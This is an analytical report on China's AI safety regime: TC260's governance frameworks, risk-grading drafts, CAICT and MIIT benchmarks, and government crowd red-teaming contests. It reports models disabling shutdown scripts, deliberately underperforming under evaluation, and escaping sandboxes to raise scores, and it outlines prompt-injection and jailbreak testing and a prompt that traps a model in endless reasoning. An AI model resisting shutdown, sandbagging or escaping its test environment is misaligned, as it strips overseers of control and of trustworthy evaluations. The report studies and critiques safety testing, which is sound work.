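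Removing the passage did not eliminate any required test, because it was in chapter four of TC260-003 and the safety assessment covered only chapters five to eight. A provider could get "conforms" on every provision without testing for deception or weapons knowledge. TC260 may have thought the passage too vague for a national standard, or may have preferred to deal with these risks in other documents. Either way, the companies that file more than a thousand services now work from a text that omits these risks.

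### Testing capacity and legal leverage

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, accept that the current rules mainly target content and security harms, but think the rules set important precedents, including assessment before release, continuous monitoring and numerical thresholds, that regulators could extend to more severe risks.

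Chinese providers already have to maintain banks of test questions and assess their models before launch and after major updates. The CAC has handled well over a thousand filings. Under Article 19, regulators inspecting a service can require its provider to explain its training data, models and algorithms and to give them technical help. The CAC could also use its control over public launches to require new tests without waiting for a general AI law.

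Zhang and colleagues take the thresholds as evidence that regulators are willing to impose safety standards based on capabilities. This seems too strong, because the thresholds concern how often a model produces forbidden content, and a very weak model could fail them while a very dangerous one passed. Regulators could easily add a 32nd risk to the list, but testing for it properly would require biologists or security engineers, secure facilities and access to versions of the model that don't refuse requests. The staff who now check answers about history and politics could not do this testing on their own.

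ChinaTalk describes the standard's focus as censorship, and the question banks partly support this view. The standard's minimums for each risk account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank. Of these, 400 concern "socialist core values", 450 concern discrimination and 280 concern everything else. The provider can choose the topics of the remaining 870.

"Censorship" is too narrow a description of the written test, because the test also covers racism, privacy and copyright, though it may fairly describe the questions that CAC officials ask. The broader criticism, that the regime measures little besides illegal and offensive content, is well supported. Passing shows that a model rarely gives bad answers to questions like those in the bank, but not whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or would resist being shut down.

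The CAC's leverage also has limits, even over public services. In its introduction to the final standard, CSET doubts that the stricter requirements can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how fast they update their models. After a major update, the standard calls only for another in-house assessment. A model that gained dangerous abilities in an update could therefore reach the public with only its developer having tested the new version, unless the CAC required a fresh review.

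## How TC260 classifies and grades AI risks

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers the risks missing from GB/T 45654-2025, such as deception by models and advice on weapons. TC260 releases each version during China's national cybersecurity week in September. For the latest version, it brought together companies, research institutes and specialist bodies such as the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

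TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three classes by their origin:

- Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, including its models, algorithms, training data and computing facilities. A model may invent facts, for example, or an attacker may poison its training data.
- Application risks arise when people use AI badly or maliciously, or when a system acts wrongly in use. Examples include automated cyberattacks and robots that injure people.
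- Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. This class also includes the possibility that AI escapes human control.

A developer can look up a risk in chapter two of the framework, then find technical countermeasures for that class of risk in the matching section of chapter three. Chapter four covers what governments and industry should do, and chapter five gives advice for each stage from research to everyday use.

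TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists the risk that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make or obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. To counter this risk, it advises developers to keep sensitive data from these fields out of training, remove features that people might abuse, and get better at tracing what a system is finally used for. The framework gives no test for these measures, so a developer who filters the training data has followed that advice even if the finished model can still explain how to make a nerve agent.

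Version 2.0 covered flaws that spread from an open-weight model into products built on it, but the only countermeasure it listed was to strengthen the assessment of such flaws. Sheehan and Singer call the measures on open models "unsatisfying".

Because the framework is not binding, its influence comes through later standards. TC260's list of standards to implement version 1.0 included some on labelling AI-generated content, which are now in force. This is the best example so far of the framework's content becoming binding, but TC260's work on labelling began before the framework, so the framework may only have recorded a standard that was already in development.

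### What each version added

Version 1.0 had only two classes of risk, inherent and application. It divided application risks into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. Cognitive risks included feeds that show people only what they already like, and fake news.

In 2025, Version 2.0 added the derivative class, which covers effects such as job losses and energy demand. It also introduced risk grading and rearranged the safety advice by stage of development and use instead of by type of organisation, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025) reports that TC260 attributed the update to advances that were "beyond expectation", including reasoning models and small, capable open-weight models.

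The 2025 text also went further on weapons, acknowledging that broad training datasets may contain basic weapons knowledge and that some systems can look up more while answering. The advice to filter training data therefore looks inadequate, since a model with a search tool could still retrieve what the filter removed.

Version 3.0 concentrates on AI systems that take actions. It adds material on AI agents, including a separate appendix, and on embodied AI, which controls a physical body such as a robot or vehicle. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls this "a structural shift in AI governance" because agents' online actions now directly affect the physical world.

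The new version is also more specific about safeguards. TC260 complains that developers of closed models design the safety mechanisms alone, with opaque rules that outsiders struggle to audit. It also objects that users can remove or bypass the mechanisms in open models, and that nobody can repair every copy. The objection to open models applies to much of the Chinese industry.

TC260 greatly changed its treatment of loss of control over the three versions. The 2024 version listed it last under ethical risks, as the possibility that AI would one day copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The 2025 version still treated it as a future risk. In 2026 TC260 also listed related behaviour among the inherent risks of models, next to invented facts, and cited reports that such behaviour had already occurred.

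### Self-acceleration, shutdown and hidden abilities

The preface to version 3.0 describes AI as already showing a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and repeatedly improve themselves. TC260 calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. It proposes no measure of the trend, such as the share of a laboratory's research done by its own models.

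The framework has five governing principles. The fifth, added in version 2.0, concerns trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. The 2026 version of this principle identifies agents whose behaviour escapes control as a prominent risk, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. TC260 also wants research into shared international guidelines for catastrophic AI risks.

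A box in the chapter on inherent risks describes three kinds of behaviour, which TC260 attributes to industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down. They carried on with their task by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models recognised that they were under evaluation, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a more favourable result.
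- Some models broke out of an isolated test environment through a software flaw or a configuration error and intruded into real outside systems. They did this to raise their test scores.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety evaluations harder to trust. The first case also undermines the circuit breakers and one-click controls that version 2.0 of the framework recommended for extreme situations, because a shutdown control is of little use if the model can edit it. Developers would have to put the control where the model cannot reach it, then test whether it works while the model is trying to finish a task.

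The box does not name the models, their developers or the experiments. This is a weakness because how alarming a result is depends on the setup. Disabling a shutdown script is less alarming if the model was told to finish at any cost than if it was clearly told to allow shutdown. A Chinese tester who wanted to repeat the experiments would first have to find the original reports.

Loss of control is also on the CAC's public agenda. On 1 September 2026, two weeks before the release, the CAC official Wang Lihong listed five main AI security challenges, according to TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). They included extreme risks of loss of control created by leaps in model capability, as well as foreign "technological hegemony". The list does not show how high the regulator ranks loss of control.

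### Grading by scenario, intelligence and scale

Risks need to be graded as well as catalogued, because the same risk can be more serious in a power-grid controller than in a homework helper. Appendix 1 of version 3.0 sets out principles for grading. The grade depends on three factors, and the countermeasures should match the grade.

The application scenario is where and for what purpose people use the system. An invented fact does more harm in a prescription than in a game. The level of intelligence is how capable the system is, which affects how much it can do without a person. Scale is how widely people use the system, and one fault in a popular system can harm many users at once.

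Version 2.0 listed five levels of risk, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Sheehan and Singer called the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and noted that its writers wanted each sector's regulators to adapt it. A bank regulator and a health ministry could then set different rules for the same level.

The three factors suit an application with a known purpose better than they suit a frontier model. An open-weight model has no single scenario, and its developer cannot know how many people will run it. Someone grading the model itself would need to test for the most dangerous thing it can do.

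### The draft standard for AI applications

According to Mok (2026), TC260's secretariat turned the grading idea into a draft national standard, *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, issued on 15 July 2026. The draft gives developers and operators a method for classifying and grading their own applications.

According to China Briefing, the assessor first classifies the application by scenario (such as finance, healthcare or education), by task (such as generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously), and by the system's capability and autonomy. Scale, one of the framework's three factors, is not on this list, though an assessor could still consider it when judging how severe a failure would be.

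The assessor then looks for risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative effects, and ethics. The grade depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It again has five levels, which China Briefing translates as low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. The whole application gets the highest level found in any domain.

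One example is a system that sorts patients in a hospital emergency department. It uses each patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure to suggest who should see a doctor first, but a nurse decides. The scenario is healthcare and the task is decision support. The levels below are illustrative, since a real assessor would need the hospital's own data.

| Domain | What could go wrong | Possible level |
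|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker enters the hospital network through the system and shuts it down | Relatively serious |
| Information | The system reveals patients' medical records | Relatively serious |
| Physical world | The system mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, and the patient dies waiting | Major |
| Cognition and derivative effects | Nurses come to rely on the ranking and lose their own skill at sorting patients | General |
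| Ethics | The system underrates pain in older patients or speakers of a regional dialect | Relatively serious |

The overall level is major because of the physical domain alone, so better protection for medical records would not change it. If the hospital made a nurse examine every patient whom the system ranked as low priority, deaths would become less likely, and the physical risk might fall to relatively serious. The overall level would then fall to relatively serious too. Reducing the physical risk further would not lower the overall level again, because the cyber systems, information and ethics domains would all still be at relatively serious.

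If the hospital instead let the system order the queue without a nurse, the task would change from decision support to autonomous control, and the grade would probably rise.

Taking the highest level is a sensible rule for severe risks because, unlike in the filing test, good results in four domains cannot hide a grave danger in the fifth. But the overall grade may depend on one disputed judgement, and a company that wants a lower grade would know to contest it.

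The comment period for the draft probably ended on 13 September 2026, and TC260 may now be revising the text. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* both give the end date as 13 September 2027, which China Briefing considers unusually late. The 2026 date is more likely because it falls exactly 60 days after the draft came out, and TC260 also allowed 60 days for the seven drafts it released in August.

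TC260 is preparing more detailed documents for particular sectors. In July 2026 it called for organisations to help draft guidance on AI applications in finance, healthcare and broadcasting, according to China Briefing. That month WG9 also discussed safety rules for AI in several industries, and Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) reported that standards for six fields would soon go out for public comment. A healthcare document could give the hospital much more detail than the general draft, such as which errors in sorting patients count as major.

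Bodies close to the sector regulators have already helped write TC260's January 2026 draft practice guide on AI application safety, which sets out general principles. They include the statistics centre of the National Health Commission, an information centre of the education ministry and two of China's largest state banks.

### The nine principles of TC260-005

TC260-005, the May 2026 ethics and safety guide, covers the development, provision and use of AI applications, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Its nine principles cover human well-being, respect for life, fairness, risk management, transparency, privacy, human control, cooperative governance and shared benefits (as translated in SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, 2026).

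At a minimum, the guide also requires keeping humans in control, preventing misuse of data and paying attention to vulnerable groups. Service providers should let people opt out and should have a way to intervene in an emergency. The hospital could use this as a checklist. It would learn that patients should be able to decline the automated ranking, but not how fast staff must be able to override it.

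### Thresholds, tests and decision-makers

Suppose the emergency department sees 200 patients a day, and the system ranks one in 2,000 dangerously low. Using a method based on likelihood and severity, one assessor might call the error unlikely because it affects 0.05% of patients, while another might call it almost certain because it happens about once every ten days. China Briefing's account of the draft mentions no figure that would decide between these ratings, such as a number of errors per year or a period over which to count them.

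The gap is wider for frontier risks. TC260's box on models that hide their abilities sets no limit on how often a model may do this and specifies no test for detecting it. The red and yellow lines in the frontier risk framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI are at least an attempt to define where a risk becomes intolerable.

It is also unclear who has the final word on a grade. Under the draft, developers and operators grade their own applications, and they have an interest in a low grade if a high one later brings stricter duties. According to China Briefing, regulators could eventually attach heavier filing, assessment or licensing requirements to the upper levels. Someone other than the company would then have to check the grade, possibly the CAC, a sector regulator or a testing institute such as CAICT.

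Defenders of broad categories argue that regulators and companies must agree on what counts as a risk before anyone can write a test for it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls version 1.0 a "toolbox" whose main value was to prepare for more detailed rules. Wen argues that safeguards should depend on the level of each specific risk, which requires some way of sorting risks. Wen also expects that regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark even though it is not mandatory. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Sheehan and Singer quote, credits version 2.0 with bringing existential risks into policy discussion.

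One objection is that the documents are not binding. A developer can agree with every principle, grade its own product as low risk and release a dangerous model without breaching the framework. Sheehan and Singer add that the science of measuring AI risks is immature everywhere, so a regulator trying to enforce the categories would not yet have reliable tests for many of them.

The critics are right about the present, and the defenders' prediction has been more accurate on some subjects than others. Labelling did become a binding standard, but labels are easy to check. The record on frontier risks is poor so far. It includes the omissions in GB/T 45654-2025 and TC260's guide to AI emergencies, which came out a week after version 2.0. The guide gives a method for grading security incidents, but AI Safety in China found that it does not explicitly address frontier risks. If categories do lead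 to tests, the box in version 3.0 is an obvious place to start, since a tester could turn each of its three behaviours into an experiment with a pass mark.

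## State testing by CAICT and the industry ministry

CAICT, the research and testing institute under the industry ministry (MIIT), already runs scored tests of AI models, though most cover less alarming problems than models resisting shutdown. Its testers check chatbots for false answers and attack coding models with malicious instructions. It also certifies products ranging from smartphones to security software. Certification is voluntary, and the public rarely learns which models did badly.

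### How a CAICT evaluation runs

In 2026, CAICT publicly invited Chinese companies to register for its first batch of AI safety evaluations, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish results afterwards, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI.

In another 2026 call, for an evaluation of AI marketing and customer-service platforms, CAICT listed the kinds of organisation it wanted, including suppliers of call-centre platforms and businesses that had already built such systems. To register, applicants had to scan a QR code and fill in an online form by 30 June.

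The test probably determines what the company hands over next. A phone maker would have to lend CAICT a handset, while a model developer could provide either an account on its service or a copy of the model's weights. With only an account, testers see answers that have passed through the company's guardrails, so they may learn little about the underlying model from a good score. If the weights are public, CAICT can test the model without the developer's help.

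For some evaluations, CAICT divides a broad quality into many small checks. In April 2026 it launched a test of "skills", which are packaged instructions that an AI agent can load for a particular job. The test has 15 indicators and more than 70 detailed items under three headings (trustworthy execution, controllable invocation and reliable compliance), according to gmt8press' *China Information and Communications Research Institute initiates the first batch* (2026). To test a model's answers, the testers instead send it a large number of prompts and count how many answers are harmful or false.

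gmt8press's *State Grid Nanrui Ruizhi Security Large Model* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity model from a State Grid company passed a CAICT evaluation of more than 20 capabilities, such as detecting malicious emails, malicious network traffic and attacks on websites. It calls the model the first in the energy industry to earn this "authoritative certification".

The certificate has commercial value but little legal weight. The filing documents described in the CAC's rules do not include it, so a company that fails a CAICT test, or never takes one, can still file and launch its chatbot. Each certificate covers only the version that CAICT tested.

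### The five categories of 2026

CAICT sorted the tests in its first 2026 batch into five categories. ChinAI picked out an example from each:

- Internal safety concerns the AI system itself. One test covers the safety of models that write code.
- Platform safety includes a test of how trustworthy a company's platform for developing large models is.
- Application safety includes a test of AI smartphones.
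- AI used for security includes a test of how well agents can automate security work.
- Infrastructure safety includes an assessment of the "AI coding autonomy rate".

The last name is easy to misread because the usual Chinese word for autonomy, *zizhu*, can also mean independence from foreign suppliers. If CAICT used it in that sense, the test measures how much of a system's code was developed in China, not how much an AI system does without supervision. That meaning would fit a category about infrastructure.

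A high score in the fourth category is meant to be a good result, but a tester looking for frontier risk would treat it as a warning, because an agent that finds software flaws quickly is useful to attackers as well as defenders. This matters less for a model like State Grid's, since spotting a malicious email is very different from discovering unknown flaws in other people's software.

CAICT also helps write the requirements for smartphones. Its terminal laboratory has a leading role in a draft industry standard on AI device security, and CAICT plans to develop the technical requirements and the testing system together. This should keep the test close to the standard, but anything the laboratory overlooks in one is likely to be missing from the other.

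### The AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT's main tool for testing models is the AI Safety Benchmark, which it launched in April 2024 with AIIA, the industry alliance it manages. More than 30 organisations helped build it. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a report on AI safety governance published in January 2026, the benchmark has more than a million test items and over 20 attack methods. The items cover more than 30 types of safety problem under three headings: "bottom lines and red lines", data security, and social ethics. These red lines are limits set by compliance rules, mostly on content, rather than the thresholds of intolerable risk in frontier safety policies.

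The attacks test a model's safeguards. Some disguise a harmful request. In a prompt injection, the tester hides an instruction in a document and asks the model to summarise the document. Comparing the share of harmful answers with and without the attack shows how well the safeguards resist it.

The focus of CAICT's tests has changed from round to round. The first round, in April 2024, was fairly broad and included topics that CAICT called "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025). In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, against prompt injection and other attacks. The results for the first quarter of 2025, published on 8 May, covered only hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact.

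Jeff Ding, who writes ChinAI, checked three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that only CAICT's still received regular updates. SuperCLUE-Safety had last added models in January 2024, and the Flames benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University had not changed since December 2023. Ding worried that CAICT's benchmark was shrinking too, but withdrew that judgement after learning of its tests of coding models.

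CAICT tests for two kinds of hallucination. To find factual errors, testers compare answers with authoritative sources or a set of standard answers. They also check whether an answer contradicts the user's input or earlier parts of the conversation. The institute reports hallucination rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for multimodal ones. All 15 models in one set of results exceeded 10%, though their rates varied widely, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. These rates depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so a 10% rate does not mean that one in ten everyday answers is wrong.

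In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark into five parts: content, protection, applications, scenarios and "frontier". The January report gives no results for the frontier part, and CAICT did not add deception to its list of test topics until a month later.

### Coding models and other findings from 2025

CAICT's tests of coding models probably come closer to a frontier risk than its other published work from 2025, because a model that writes software can also write malware. CAICT's staff built risky examples from code in open-source projects, then used prompt attacks to produce malicious instructions. The resulting set has more than 15,000 items and covers nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 methods of attack.

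In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI gives the distribution:

| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT did not name the two high-risk models. Eleven models were at medium or high risk, and only six of the models tested came from DeepSeek and Zhipu, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been in those two risk groups. Alibaba did not necessarily do worst of the three companies, since all six DeepSeek and Zhipu models may also have been at medium or high risk.

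The design tests safeguards better than it tests capability. A weak model that agreed to write malware could look dangerous even if its code did not work, while a much stronger model that refused would look safe. A capability test would have to check whether the model, with its refusals removed, could break into a realistic target.

CAICT's safety research report of November 2025, which ChinAI summarises, repeats the coding results and adds several others. With the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT tested the full 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. About 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss this content, which R1's users can often read.

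Another finding was that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful output three times as often under attack, an increase of 200%. The rate could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, which would call for very different responses.

The November report also covers a flaw that Peking University researchers found in R1. The harmless-looking prompt "The distance between two paths in a tree" could make the model reason endlessly, and so could strings of random characters. An attacker could use this to waste a provider's computing power. The flaw is closer to an ordinary software bug than to loss of control, and the operator can end the process.

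### The industry ministry's new benchmark

On 13 July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another institute under MIIT, published a notice recruiting companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for large models. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that applications were due the next day. Given the short deadline, the centre may already have had most of its partners in mind.

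The benchmark's six planned dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Testers will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, in which software feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs to find failures. They will check for hallucination, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

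According to Chen, the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654-2025, the standard behind the CAC's filing test, also has 31 risks in five groups. The centre has very probably adopted that list, especially as it wants the platform to support industry compliance. If so, a company could use the benchmark to practise for filing, but the benchmark would omit frontier risks, as the standard does. "Value alignment" in this setting probably means giving answers that fit official and social values, so it is probably not an exception.

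The centre justified the project by arguing that existing frameworks do not meet complex governance needs and that industry needs a standardised testing platform. CAICT, which belongs to the same ministry, had already been running a benchmark for two years. But in its January report, CAICT complained that the industry had no authoritative, shared system of safety tests and that different institutions' results were hard to compare. A second benchmark will make this worse unless MIIT picks one or gets the two institutes to use the same scoring.

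The centre does not appear to have published a test set or any results by early December 2026.

### Other state testing centres

Shanghai's information security testing and certification centre opened a public testing platform on 14 September 2026. 上海经信委 (2026), the city's economy and information technology commission, describes it as the first of its kind in China. Its model-testing module automatically checks for illegal content, discrimination and factual errors, then gives the company a verdict and suggests improvements. Other modules check AI-generated content against the mandatory labelling standard, detect deepfakes and look for flaws in code. The platform is open to companies across China and is aimed especially at small ones, which may lack their own testing staff.

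The centre promises that the platform will correctly classify at least 95% of a model's outputs when checking for violations. That is accurate enough for a quick check but rather coarse for testing against the filing standard's 90% pass mark. Suppose the platform is right 95% of the time on both clean and violating answers. If 92% of a service's answers were clean, the platform would count only 87.8% as clean, and the service would seem to fail. About 94.4% of its answers would have to be clean for the platform to count 90%. People would have to review the disputed answers before a company relied on the result.

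*Abandoned?* reports that the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, published DSPSafeBench with the SuperCLUE group in December 2024. This security benchmark includes prompts that test resistance to jailbreaks. In May 2026 CNCERT announced a cybersecurity testing initiative for AI under the guidance of the CAC and other agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026).

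Some state-backed testing covers much more than models. 新京报's *求索”4.0上线！国内首个人工智能全产业链评测基准发布* (2026) reports that version 4.0 of Qiusuo, a benchmark system based on national AI standards, was released in October. The system gives chip and model makers a common test procedure and includes computing power, algorithms, products, industrial uses and safety governance.

### Which tests reach frontier risks

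CAICT's staff know about loss of control. The January report describes experiments by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests despite an explicit instruction to allow it. This looks like the kind of experiment behind TC260's box on models that disable shutdown scripts, and a Chinese laboratory could use it as a starting point for repeating the work. CAICT also cites research in which models behaved more safely when they were being tested.

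CAICT's own published tests mostly cover risks other than dangerous capabilities. The same report presents its AI Safety Benchmark as an example of content safety testing. For tests of dangerous capabilities, its examples are American: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and METR, an independent evaluator. CAICT describes tests of autonomy and deception as an area to explore, and the methods it lists also come from foreign researchers. One is the honeypot, a task that looks routine but is designed to reveal abilities the model is hiding, particularly in chemistry and biology.

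| Test | What it mainly measures | Bearing on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| First benchmark round, April 2024 | A broad range of safety topics, including "appeal for power" | Slight |
| Attack tests, late 2024 | Whether safeguards withstand attack | Indirect |
| Hallucination tests, 2025 | Reliability | Little or none |
| Coding models, July 2025 | Response to malicious coding instructions | Partial, for cyberattacks |
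| MIIT centre's benchmark, planned | Content, fairness, privacy and reliability | Little, from the published outline |
| Shanghai platform | Illegal content, bias and factual errors | Little or none |

The questions about power in the 2024 round are the closest of these to a test for loss of control. If the testers only asked the model about its wishes, its answers were weak evidence, because a model can deny wanting power and still disable a shutdown script that interferes with a task.

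None of the tests in the table measures weapons uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of making a weapon. CAICT acknowledges in the January report that the probability of someone using AI for biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate, but an uplift test does not need that probability. Testers can compare how well novices plan or carry out harmless stand-in tasks with and without the model. This requires specialists and suitable laboratories, while CAICT's published methods consist mainly of prompts and automated attacks.

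The frontier part of the reorganised benchmark and the later addition of deception suggest that CAICT wants to move in this direction. The coding tests show that it can build a large, technical test set and publish uncomfortable results. It has the organisation to run frontier tests, but the published results do not yet show that it has expertise in biology or chemistry.

### Voluntary entry and anonymous failures

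CAICT defends voluntary testing in its January report by arguing that models change too fast for fixed standards or later repairs to control the risks, and that no single company can manage those risks alone. It says testing tied to the industry's own commitments would verify companies' disclosures, make models more transparent, and give people more confidence in using them. CAICT had already promised in July 2025 to implement AIIA's safety commitments through disclosure and test verification, according to the Chinese cybersecurity platform 安全内参 (2025).

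This approach is defensible because companies are more likely to share information with a tester that cannot punish them, and because CAICT can revise a test much faster than TC260 can revise a national standard. Withholding model names probably helps too, since Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek might have objected strongly if CAICT had named the two high-risk coding models. Developers can still learn from the pattern of failures.

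But voluntary entry skews the sample. A company that expects to do badly can stay away, or test its model privately first and enter only when it is ready. Suppose 20 companies enter an evaluation and 12 pass. If CAICT and the companies publicise only the passes, a customer sees 12 certificates and cannot tell the eight that failed from the many that never entered. CAICT could largely fix this by publishing the number of entrants and the pass rate for each test, without naming anyone.

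The problem could be worse if entrants pay for their evaluations, because CAICT would then have a reason to keep them happy. A test that most companies failed would soon lose customers. Fees are normal in product certification, so they would not by themselves make the results untrustworthy, but they would make outside checks of the scoring more important. CAICT also has other ties to the industry. It manages the alliance to which many developers belong, and the acknowledgements in its January report include Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

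CAICT's claim that testing can verify what companies disclose is the hardest to reconcile with anonymous results. If a developer says it carefully red-teams its coding models and CAICT rates one of them high-risk, outsiders can't connect the two unless CAICT names the model. A bank that used a Qwen, GLM or DeepSeek coding model in 2025 could learn that two of the 15 models tested were high-risk, but not whether its programmers were using either of them.

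## Government-run red-teaming contests

CAICT's staff design most of the attacks in its tests. In a crowd test, the organiser instead invites outside hackers to attack real products and report the flaws they find. Chinese organisers call these hackers "white hats" because they have the owner's permission.

### The crowd test of 2025

CNCERT ran China's first national crowd test of large models in 2025 under the CAC's guidance. It announced the results during national cybersecurity week that September. By its count, 559 registered hackers tested 15 products from 10 companies, including general chatbots, models for particular industries, AI agents and platforms for developing models.

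The hackers found 281 flaws. CNCERT classified 177 (63%) as specific to large models. The other 104 were conventional security flaws that a website could have even without a model behind it.

Prompt injection was the most common type of model flaw. Testers also got products to leak information, produce improper content and waste large amounts of computing power, as Peking University's researchers did with DeepSeek's R1. CNCERT praised products from Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba and the phone maker Vivo for having relatively few flaws.

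These results are weak evidence about frontier risk. Testers could have reported weapons advice from a chatbot as improper content, but such a report does not show whether the advice would work. Crowd tests of finished products also measure safeguards more than capability.

### From a report to a repair

An AI contest needs controls on which hackers take part and what they do, since a tester who breaks into a chatbot may be able to read other people's conversations. CFCA, a certification authority for the financial sector, has described the usual controls in detail. It opened a crowd-testing service for banks and insurers in September 2026 and can call on 1,000 hackers and 300 finance specialists, according to 中华网's *CFCA安全响应中心 · 正式上线* (2026), a promotional article. The bank, CFCA, the certified hackers and an outside auditor check one another, and CFCA records all test traffic so that it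 can trace what each person did. CFCA complains that general crowd-testing platforms do too little to check hackers' backgrounds.

A reviewer then tries to reproduce each reported flaw. This is usually easy for a software bug but harder for a flaw in a model, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a prompt gets a harmful answer one time in five, a reviewer who tries it five times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no harmful answer (0.8^5). The organiser needs a rule on how many times to repeat a prompt and how many harmful answers confirm a flaw. Crowd tests generally score confirmed flaws by severity and reward only the first person to report each one.

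Developers are required to fix flaws by law, not by the contest. The Cybersecurity Law requires providers of network products and services to act immediately when they discover a security flaw, and to inform users and the authorities. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop the service from generating it, correct the problem (for example by further training) and report it. But some of the failures that matter most for frontier safety may fall under neither rule. For example, a model that falsely reports finishing a task has not necessarily produced illegal content, and officials may not regard its behaviour as a security flaw.

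### What a count of flaws can show

Contests can find problems that a question bank misses because hackers can change their approach after every answer, while the banks used for filing contain questions that the provider or its agency wrote in advance. Hackers can also combine a weakness in the model with one in the surrounding software. A list of questions about history or discrimination would not reveal that an agent can be tricked into sending a user's files to a stranger.

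The number of flaws found is much harder to interpret. The 2025 test produced about 19 flaws per product, or one for every two testers. The same people would probably have found more with more time or bigger prizes, and a larger group might have too. A contest on language models at the Def Con hacker convention in Las Vegas attracted 2,200 people, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, about four times as many as CNCERT's.

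CNCERT's praise for particular products has the same problem. If testers found 10 flaws in one product and 30 in another, the first may be safer, or testers may have put a third as much effort into it. To compare the products fairly, a customer would need to know how many hours testers spent on each and what rewards they could earn.

A count of reported flaws also does not give a failure rate, because one flaw might be a prompt that works every time and another a prompt that works once in 100 attempts. A fixed set of questions is better for measuring that rate. In a July 2026 test that used the same 313 high-risk science questions on 38 models, 7.6% of direct attacks succeeded, according to 科学网's *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* (2026).

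Organisers could estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by keeping duplicate reports. Suppose two teams test the same product independently. The first finds 60 flaws, the second finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 100. Together the teams found 80, leaving about 20 undiscovered. The true total would be higher if some flaws were easy to find and both teams found those first. Even so, a rough estimate of what remains would be more useful to a regulator than the number found. A contest that rewards only the first report discourages people from submitting the duplicates this method needs.

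### Exercises and flaw databases in 2026

It is unclear whether CNCERT repeated the crowd test of models in 2026. More public information is available about tests of AI as a defender.

In an attack-defence exercise, one side tries to break into working networks while the other tries to detect and stop the attack. The Ministry of Public Security has led a national exercise of this kind, known as Huwang ("protecting the network"), since 2016. Its detailed results are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell to what extent AI models have become targets.

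A separate test in May 2025 set AI systems four defensive tasks. In the first, an AI agent had to detect suspicious emails, commands and network traffic, work out which belonged to the same attack, and propose a response. Another task was to pick out the real attacks from a large number of security alerts. The organisers scored entrants partly on accuracy and the share of attacks they missed, so this test did produce failure rates.

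In one task the AI also had to write a program to confirm that a known flaw was real. Defenders need such programs to check whether their systems are exposed, but attackers can use the same skill. The AI testing initiative that CNCERT announced in May 2026 may have been a later round of this kind of test.

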